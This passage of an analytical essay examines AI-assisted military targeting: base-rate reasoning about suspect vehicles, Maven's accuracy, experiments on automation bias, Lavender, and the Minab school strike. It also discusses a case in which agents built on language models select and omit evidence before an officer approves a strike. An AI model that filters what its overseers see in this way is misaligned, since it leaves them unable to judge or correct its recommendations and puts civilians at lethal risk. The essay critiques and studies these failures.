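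Bolinger lists several explanations. According to Judith Jarvis Thomson, good evidence must have the right kind of causal connection to the fact it supports. David Enoch and colleagues say it must be sensitive, meaning we would not have it if the accusation were false. An eyewitness who saw this prisoner strike the guard would probably not say so if he had been in the shed. But we would have the same statistic, that 24 of the 25 prisoners are guilty, even if he were the innocent one.

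The same problem arises when the only evidence against a man is that most men on a certain road are fighters. With a ratio of 4, the formula forbids killing him if "most" means 60% but permits it if "most" means 96%, in which case a critic needs another reason to object.

A defender of statistical evidence can reply, as Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that all evidence depends on generalisations. We trust an eyewitness because people who report seeing something in good light are usually right, which is a claim about a group. A defender can add that a court loses little by waiting for better evidence, while a soldier who waits may die. If the 24 prisoners were about to attack a second guard, the guard could hardly ignore that nearly everyone in the yard was dangerous.

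This is a good reason not to ignore statistics, and a commander who ignored base rates would kill more civilians. But using statistics to spare people is different from using them as the main reason to kill someone. A commander who kills a man because many of his neighbours are fighters gives him grounds for complaint, which a family has no reason to share if the commander spares them because few vehicles on the road are hostile.

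Bolinger examines a related civilian case, in which someone shoots a harmless stranger and defends the shooting by citing crime rates among people of the stranger's race or sex. She argues that most such statistics are much weaker evidence than people think. In the United States in 2015, men committed about 80% of violent crimes, but at most about 0.6% of men committed one that year. Even that figure covers violence at any point in the year, while the person deciding whether to shoot needs to know whether the stranger is attacking now.

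She also points out that everyone belongs to many groups. You belong to the group made up of yourself and 99 assassins, 99% of whom are killers, but this is no evidence that you are one. Group membership helps predict violence only if there is some reason to connect it with the choice to be violent. For example, people may have joined the group because they are violent, or it may pressure them to be. Traveling on a road that leads only to a training camp might meet this condition, because few people would take it for any other reason, but traveling on the only road to a village well would not.

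Even a relevant statistic may add little to what the observer already knows. Bolinger imagines a fleet of nine safe minivans and one motorcycle. The fact that 90% of the fleet is safe does not make the motorcycle any safer. Similarly, if soldiers can see that a man is leading goats and has no weapon, a statistic about all men on the road may not help them much, because most of those men are doing something else.

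Bolinger's deeper objection is moral. If soldiers treat every man on the road as a probable fighter, innocent men who live there face a higher risk of death whenever they leave home. This risk rises with the share of their neighbours who fight, which they can't change. Bolinger argues that facts outside a person's control can't remove his right to life.

She makes an exception for members of violent gangs who choose to display their membership. If I tell you I don't need my car on Tuesday, I can't complain when you borrow it, even if I needed it for an interview. Someone who wears a gang's badge similarly has a weaker complaint if others take him for a threat. A military uniform is an even clearer signal. Being a man of military age, which US forces reportedly treated as a sign in some signature strikes, sends no message, and neither does driving past a warning shot without realising it was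 a warning.

Bolinger limits her argument to one person defending against another, and accepts that active war zones may be an exception to her claim that most strangers are harmless. Soldiers can also plausibly argue that a person's presence on a road through a battlefield is better evidence of danger than a stranger's race is on an American street. But an army can usually find out more about a particular person than a lone pedestrian can, so it is harder to excuse an army for killing someone on a statistic alone. If a man on the road is not threatening anyone and soldiers can follow or stop him with little risk or effort, killing him is not necessary, even if 96% of the people there are fighters.

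The van is a harder case because the commander has evidence about both this driver and other vehicles. The 93% estimate combines the driver's behaviour with a guess that 1 in 10 vehicles near the raid is hostile. With a base rate of 5 in 1,000, the same behaviour gives only 38%, so whether the commander strikes the van depends on how many other vehicles are hostile. Bolinger's objection to letting facts about other people decide who loses a right therefore applies here too. A commander who takes the objection seriously can still use the higher base rate, since ignoring it could get soldiers killed, but has a further reason to give the driver a clear chance to stop.

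## Whether a machine can weigh context

A commander who decides how much the other vehicles on a road should count against this one is judging context. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think no machine can do that. Their argument has three premises:

1. Deciding whether someone is a lawful target takes judgement about context.
2. Nobody can write that judgement down as a set of rules.
3. Machines can only follow rules.

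If all three are true, a machine can't make the decision properly, however good its cameras are. The same would apply to software that recommends attacking the van, though a person could still overrule it.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller set out the argument that machines cannot weigh context, though they reject it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that protecting civilians requires "difficult and highly contextual" assessments of conduct, intent and causality. The roboticist Noel Sharkey gives three reasons for doubting that machines could make such assessments. Their sensors might detect a human but reveal little else about the person. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Finally, computers may not be capable of the common sense that soldiers use.

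### Testing the premises

In response to the first premise, Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law requires much less understanding than critics assume. He is right about many targets. An enemy tank, for example, is a military objective whatever its crew intend to do.

He and Trabucco also break two harder cases into recognition tasks. In one, a civilian truck is parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies for civilian use rather than, say, ammunition. In the other, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. The attacker has to recognise that the women are wearing civilian clothes with no fighters' insignia, that they are cutting grass rather than digging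 trenches, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles.

Most of these tasks depend on appearance, but appearance doesn't show what the truck's cargo is for. Bags of cement look the same whether they are going to a school or a bunker. Similarly, a machine could correctly recognise a white van with three people in it, driving unlit past a warning shot, and still be unable to determine whether they were a family. The first premise is therefore true of the van, though not of the tank.

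*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) proposes using language models to coordinate military devices. Its rules for an automated checkpoint show why the second premise is plausible. They forbid lethal force unless "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and require the system to keep monitoring if intent is ambiguous. The rules are sensible, but they don't specify what evidence would confirm hostile intent, which is the hard part. Programmers could add "driving on after a warning", but they would then need exceptions for drivers who couldn't see the warning, for nights when gunfire drowned it out, and for failed brakes. Someone would have to interpret each exception too.

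The third premise is the weakest. Developers teach a modern vision system to recognise a van by giving it many labelled pictures, not by writing rules. Training adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers match the labels. The finished program carries out fixed arithmetic, but that arithmetic is not a list of rules about vans, and usually nobody can turn it into one.

A machine may therefore be able to learn judgement that nobody can put into words. If the radar officer on HMS Gloucester recognised the missile by how far from the coast it appeared, without realising that he was using this cue, a system trained on recordings could have learned the same pattern.

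Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend a version of the argument that takes account of learned systems. They think people respond to situations in ways nobody can codify, and that if anyone could, developers would probably have built those abilities into machines already. This doesn't follow, because learned systems already do many things nobody has codified. Wood and Rebera argue more convincingly that developers can't train a targeting system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A system trained only to identify enemy soldiers could classify him correctly and miss the reason someone might hesitate to kill him.

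With vans, the training data would be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose a force has attacked 1,000 vehicles, of which 800 carried fighters and 200 carried civilians, and discovered only one in ten of its mistakes. Its records would list 980 hostile vehicles and 20 civilian ones. A system that reproduced those labels perfectly would score 100% against the records but label 180 civilian vehicles as hostile.

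People also face unfamiliar situations, and they rely on general knowledge when they do. Large language models have a great deal of this knowledge too, because their training text covers harvests, curfews and frightened drivers. A model might suggest an innocent explanation that appears nowhere in a targeting database. Finding out whether it would suggest the right one for this van requires testing, because arguments about rules cannot settle the question in advance.

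### The man with the goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) watching a man who had come near him on a mountainside in Afghanistan. Scharre couldn't tell whether the man was a goatherd or a fighter. He was talking, and might have been reporting the Americans' position over a radio. Then he began to sing. Scharre thought it unlikely that anyone would sing a military report, and concluded that the man was just herding goats.

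Singing could be strong evidence, though nobody drawing up a list of cues would have thought of it. If one goatherd in five would sing in those few minutes but only one enemy scout in a hundred would, hearing the song should lower a 50% suspicion that the person is a scout to about 5%. Software trained to spot rifles and radios could not have used the song. A more general model might have interpreted it, but only with a microphone close enough to pick it up.

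A human crew watching silent video from a drone would have missed the song too. Scharre was near enough to hear the man and willing to wait, even though that put him in danger if the man was a scout. His story is good evidence that unexpected details matter, but weaker evidence that only a human could use them.

### The case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could be more patient than soldiers. As Trabucco and Heller summarise his case, a frightened soldier may shoot first, but a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can follow a policy of "first do no harm" and keep gathering information even if that means its own destruction. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors than human eyes, to combine information from more sources more quickly, and to be free of fear, hatred and exhaustion. He thinks they would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which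 people disregard information that doesn't fit the attack they expect. Machines working alongside soldiers could also report any crimes they recorded. Arkin thinks using such machines is morally required if they would save innocent lives.

Self-preservation matters most at a checkpoint. A robot could stand 300 metres up the road and let a car come right up to it, because a bomb would destroy only equipment. A remotely controlled robot would have the same advantage, so this is a good reason to put a machine at the roadside but a much weaker one to let it decide when to fire. In the van case, the soldiers at the house are at risk, so a machine that didn't need to protect itself would still have to weigh the danger to them. The crew in the Uruzgan case misread the convoy even though they were in Nevada and in no danger.

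Machines may also be prone to something like scenario fulfilment. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a detail the researchers had changed, and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. A system that has learned what a typical car bomb attack looks like could make a similar mistake with a van that differs from the pattern in one important detail.

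Trabucco and Heller complain that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to see enemies. They propose that researchers list the mental tasks required to comply with each rule of the law of war, measure how well machines and soldiers perform each task, and estimate how much both could improve. Researchers could then identify the situations in which one would probably do better than the other. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to eventually do better in at least some of them. Heller, writing alone, goes further and calls it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers ever will.

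It is reasonable to ask for a fair comparison between soldiers and machines, but soldiers' mistakes don't show that machines would make fewer. A tired gunner's error affects one checkpoint, while a flaw in widely used software can affect every unit that uses it. Developers could correct the flaw everywhere at once, provided someone noticed it.

### Detecting a van, classifying it and inferring its purpose

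Whether software is good enough depends on the task, and software that is excellent at detecting and classifying the van could still be useless at inferring its purpose. Detecting the van means noticing that there is a vehicle on the road. Classifying it means recognising it as a van rather than a lorry or a tank. Inferring its purpose means working out why the people in it are driving towards the house.

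Maven, the Pentagon's computer-vision programme, was initially poor even at detection. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, reports that when Maven's team first sent its software to Somalia in 2017, special operations troops found it useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

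Classification later improved but was still less accurate than people. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30%.

These numbers are for old software, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable figures for the versions it used in 2025 and 2026. Its heavy use of Maven in the war with Iran doesn't show how often the software was right. A system's usefulness also depends on which errors its developers try hardest to avoid, because software that rarely misses a threat will usually raise more false alarms. According to Inside Story, Maven's team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seems to have paid little attention to civilian casualties.

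Tests of general-purpose models provide a more recent but indirect measure of machine vision. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions on tasks such as counting objects, reading signs and judging positions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To test consistency, the researchers gave each model four versions of each question and four attempts at each version. On average, the same five models got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the questions.

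Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path was the most common cause, followed by miscounting. Many errors occurred because one object was partly hidden behind another. All of these would matter to a strike cell, which needs to know which way the van is heading, how many people are in it, and whether a small figure in the back seat is a child.

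Running the software several times and taking the most common answer would help only partly, because about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. Asking a different model would not fully solve the problem either, because 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question. Letting the model reason for longer helps little with visual questions. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

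These results don't show that people see better than the models. The human volunteers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not measure their consistency. The researchers selected questions that some model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary pictures. The tests did not use drone video, on which a specialised detector might do better or worse than a general model.

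Good detection can save lives even if a machine cannot judge purpose. Kraus reports that one member of Maven's team claimed the ten civilians killed in Kabul would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might well have spotted the child visible two minutes before the launch. But the strike cell had already detected Ahmadi's car and correctly classified it as a white Corolla. Its main mistake was misjudging why he was driving it, which a better object detector would not have corrected.

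### Can software infer a purpose?

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about whether autonomous weapons for ground operations could be programmed to comply with the Geneva Conventions. A commission he chaired concluded in 2014 that they could not. In June 2026, in remarks that became Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he argued that recent AI should make this possible. A human decision-maker asks how reliable the identification is, how much harm civilians would suffer, and whether there is time to wait. Omand calls these "weighted trade-offs" rather than "mystical intuitions". Commanders could set the weights in advance, and the system would log how it applied them.

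Such a log would be better than an unexplained hunch. But commanders can set weights without knowing how likely the van is to be hostile. In the earlier example, that probability was 93% or 77% depending on whether local families drive unlit after curfew. If the system displayed its assumption about this, an officer could correct it. Displaying only the 93% would hide the fact that the figure depends on that assumption.

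Researchers have started testing language models on the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) bases its questions on the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, in twelve categories. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in extreme simulated situations for blind spots about international law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often models choose to strike purely civilian targets in simulated conflicts. It separately counts strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, which may be lawful but require a careful assessment of proportionality.

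A model that chooses to attack an obviously civilian target is unfit to recommend strikes. But passing these tests would not show that a model can judge the van. To count strikes on civilian targets, researchers have to decide beforehand which targets are civilian, whereas the commander doesn't know whether the van is. A model could state the rule of distinction perfectly and still mistake a family for fighters.

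Kelly and colleagues planned a category of questions about finding the most likely outcome from the evidence, which is closer to the relevant skill. None of those questions passed their quality checks, so the final test does not include that category. There seems to be no public test of how well current software infers a driver's purpose from the kind of information a strike cell has.

### Somalia before and after Maven

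Without a direct test, one can ask whether strikes harmed fewer civilians after Maven arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used records from the monitoring group Airwars to examine this for Somalia, where the military introduced the software in December 2017. The table gives the figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, with deaths per strike calculated from the totals.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
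|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

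Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the near-certainty requirement for strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. Some strikes in the second period probably didn't use it, because the troops disconnected it at first. The number of strikes is also uncertain, because New America warns that several forces carry out strikes in Somalia and that observers may attribute another country's strike to the United States.

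Shabibi acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from such data. Her more limited conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somalia figures don't support that either. Maven may still have contributed to the deaths by helping the military find more targets, since more strikes lead to more mistakes even if accuracy stays the same.

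A newer comparison would be harder to make. The United States had carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), but U.S. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

The military has occasionally linked Maven to particular strikes. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said the software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A single case can't show whether people working without the software would have done better.

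### What a fair test would need

To compare people and machines on cases like the van, researchers would first have to know who was in each vehicle. Strike records are a bad source, for the reasons already given. Soldiers could instead stop and search a random sample of vehicles, including ones that nobody suspects. These searches would not cover drivers who ignore warnings, so researchers would also have to stage approaches with role-players, although role-players don't panic like a family under fire. Thorough investigations of past strikes, including site visits, could fill some of the gap.

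A test of whether a machine can weigh context would have to reflect how rare hostile vehicles are on the road. Suppose a system flags 90% of hostile vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it classifies 92.5% of vehicles correctly. But among 10,000 vehicles of which 50 are hostile, it flags 45 hostile vehicles and about 500 civilian ones, so only about 8% of the vehicles it flags are hostile.

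A test comparing humans with a machine should use real crews, with their usual radio traffic, workload and lack of sleep. The machine should get the same blurred video and the same two minutes. Other crews should work with the software, since that is how armed forces mostly use it now. All three groups should be free to wait, ask a question or order another warning, because a test that allows only "hostile" or "civilian" leaves out some of the commander's best options.

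The ability to weigh context should be tested separately. Kelly and colleagues used several versions of each question to check whether a model still answered correctly when unimportant details changed. Researchers could vary the van's colour in the same way, since it should make no difference. They should also vary details that ought to matter, such as whether a heavily loaded van appears in winter or at harvest time. A system or crew that gives the same probability in both seasons has not taken the context into account. The cases should come from districts that the system's training data did not cover and whose customs the crews have not had time to learn.

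A test would have to include intelligence reports as well as pictures, because some mistakes come from connecting the wrong pieces of information. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the 2022 report by Lewis and Ilachinski, describes a pilot who wrongly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. The Kabul strike cell similarly connected a tip about a white Corolla with the wrong car. Some of the reports in the test would therefore have to be accurate but about a different vehicle.

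A test comparing crews with a machine would have to be large. If crews wrongly flagged 10% of civilian vans and the machine flagged 7%, researchers would need to test each on roughly 1,400 civilian vans to have a good chance of detecting the difference. People who have studied both the crews and the software should design some of the cases to fool them, as insurgents would. The military would have to repeat the test after every major software update and whenever insurgents changed their habits.

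## Whether human approval of a machine's recommendation is a judgement

Armed forces mostly use targeting software to recommend attacks, so its mistakes do harm only if a person acts on them. The protection this gives depends on what the person does before approving. One officer might watch the video of the van, ask whether local families drive without lights, and then approve the strike. Another might approve it in five seconds because the software is usually right. In both cases, the record may show only that an officer approved the strike.

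### What approval has to include

An officer's approval of a recommended strike counts as a judgement only if it meets several conditions. The officer must be able to see the evidence behind the recommendation, including how old it is, and have time to examine it. The officer must also be free to refuse, which means that a refusal stops the strike and doesn't ruin the officer's career. Finally, the officer's reasons must help explain the outcome, so that different evidence could have led to a different decision.

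The philosopher Jovana Davidovic defends the last condition in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), where she argues that requiring a human's consent for every strike isn't enough. If an officer signs whatever appears on the screen, no strike happens without the signature, but the signature doesn't explain why the missile hit this van and not another.

Suppose a system recommends 100 targets and 10 are wrong. An officer who approves all 100 hits 10 wrong targets. A more careful officer, who approves 95% of the sound recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, hits three wrong targets but misses four or five real ones. The careful officer's approval is some evidence that a target is lawful, because its likelihood ratio is about 3, while the first officer's approval has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence.

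If the software were right 99% of the time, a careful officer would approve nearly all of its recommendations, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that officers aren't assessing them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. They do this partly to save effort, but Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues note in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that people may also defer to software because sharing a decision eases their guilt if it goes wrong. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

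Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students and repeated it with 423 adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its opinions were random.

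When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and the online group's from 65% to 41%. Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice.

The participants had some reason to change their answers. If someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot, judging independently, is right 80% of the time, they should think the robot has a 61% chance of being right when the two disagree. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They had no good evidence for this, but they had little chance to check, because nobody told them which answers were correct and they couldn't look at the symbols again. An officer who sees only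 a system's conclusion is in a similar position.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested people on a task where they could check the advice they were given. In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew more.

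*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier trials, where participants could see everything they needed to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

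The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they were also better at the task. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, about what they would have got by guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is generally sensible, but here the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer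 and had nothing to change.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested on-screen labels rather than advice. In August and September 2024 they showed 81 trainee officers in the Australian forces 12 short clips each. In each clip a stranger approached or walked past a member of a reconnaissance team, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. The labels, which imitated the output of vision software, were correct, incorrect or absent. They had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, either among the 54 in the first round or among the 27 in the second, who saw darker and blurrier clips.

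The trainees made many mistakes that a good label might have prevented. For the clearer clips, the researchers' model estimates that trainees decided correctly 94% of the time when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he held an oddly shaped camera. Decisions were no more accurate with correct labels than with incorrect ones. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error, so a system that was nearly always right might have influenced them more. The samples were also small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

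These experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but people deferred most when they could no longer look at the evidence and least when it was on their screen. They may trust machines more about facts than about morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer program could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people don't always explain their own choices accurately.

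None of the tasks is much like deciding whether to strike the van. No lives were at stake, and no participant had been on shift all night with 40 more recommendations waiting. The participants were mostly students, cadets and members of the public, not experienced targeting officers. Each task also had a right answer that depended on something visible, such as a symbol or a wing, whereas the commander has to work out why the van is coming.

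### Lavender

The Israeli military has used software called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine said reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man. It also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

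If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex could clear only the women among them, so for men the check would have been a formality.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

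Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders had chosen to require. They say this only in a footnote, and there seems to be no public record of how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a recommendation. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, this only partly answers the criticism. If commanders decided beforehand that a high score was enough, people did make a judgement, but it was about the whole list, and the reviewer of any one name may have had little left to decide.

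### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images described by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. By 11 March a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all feasible precautions.

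Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen, partly because the relevant computer systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The targeting platform also contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

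AI's role in the strike is still unclear. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site as a target.

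Accounts of the language model's role also conflict. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

The investigators' findings reached US Central Command in April, according to the television station KEYT. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The investigators' report was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

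Petraeus may well be right, but that wouldn't show that anyone had judged whether the building was a school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new and old satellite photographs. An officer could have read the whole file carefully and still approved the strike. If the reports about the alerts are accurate, other officials were given a reason for doubt and chose not to spend time on it.

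A wrong database entry can lead to civilian deaths without any AI, as it did when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The software may have mattered mainly because it let the military attack more targets with fewer people checking them. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war with Iran, 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Most of the work saved was probably routine, but a larger staff would have had more chances to notice the wall.

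### When software chooses the evidence

Davidovic argues that agents built on large language models could make final approval almost meaningless, even if the officer is careful and has plenty of time. These agents can plan a task, use other tools and remember earlier results. A commander might tell one, in ordinary language, to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would choose which cameras to use, interpret conflicting reports and decide when it had enough evidence. It could also decide when to ask for human input, whereas older software stops for input at points its developers set in advance.

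Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgement counts only if it helps explain why an attack happened.
2. The main explanation for an attack on one target and not another is usually the commander's general aims and the evidence about the targets.
3. If an agent interprets those aims and selects that evidence, it has made the choices that best explain the attack.
4. A person who then approves the attack by reasoning from the selected evidence does not supply the judgement that was missing.

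She compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that the suspect was seen near a murder and owns the type of gun used, but leave out a video that proves he was elsewhere, so the prosecutor charges an innocent man. To understand why, we would look at what the police left out, not at the prosecutor's reasoning.

The decision about the van could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent shows the commander the curfew, the headlights and the ignored warning, and the commander correctly calculates a 93% probability that the van is hostile. The agent omitted a record of the van making the same trip on each of the past nine nights, because it classed those trips as routine. If such a record is 20 times as common for civilian vans as for hostile ones, the probability should be 40%. The omission would then determine the outcome, even though the commander reasoned well and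 could have refused.

One objection is that human staff select evidence too. The drone crew in Uruzgan withheld or played down signs of innocence, so the ground commander's decision was no more independent than the prosecutor's. Davidovic could reply that when staff filter the evidence, at least a person has exercised judgement, and investigators can question that person. This difference matters more for assigning responsibility than for protecting the people in the van.

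The prosecutor example also depends on how serious the omission is. If the police had included the video, the prosecutor would have had a real decision to make, even though someone else assembled the file. Similarly, if an officer rejects a third of an agent's recommendations for good reasons, the officer's judgement partly determines which targets are hit. So Davidovic goes too far in calling human judgement ineffectual "in almost any sense". Her argument is strongest when the officer has no practical way to find out what the agent left out.

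She argues that people supervising the agent while it works would need another AI to interpret it, because it would process too much too quickly. She also doubts that the judgement of developers and testers is enough, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals and learns from earlier missions may act in ways that their intentions can't explain.

It is unclear how far armed forces already use such agents to select evidence. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the defence company Anduril, has a language model at its centre. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic, and recommends better testing, some controls that the language model can't reinterpret, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

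### Better interfaces and training

Defenders of human approval can answer that these are design faults that engineers and commanders can correct. The experiments give this answer some support, since the cadets, who had studied AI and military decision-making, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias finds that the most effective designs encourage users to verify a recommendation independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

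Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. An earlier study they cite found that this reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. But the participants in their own experiments committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Answering first probably helps much more if people can then go back to the evidence.

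Greater accuracy won't necessarily solve the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old system gets 10 targets in 100 wrong and reviewers catch seven of them. A new system gets four in 100 wrong, but its reviewers have learned to trust it and catch none. The new system leads to four mistaken strikes, one more than the old system.

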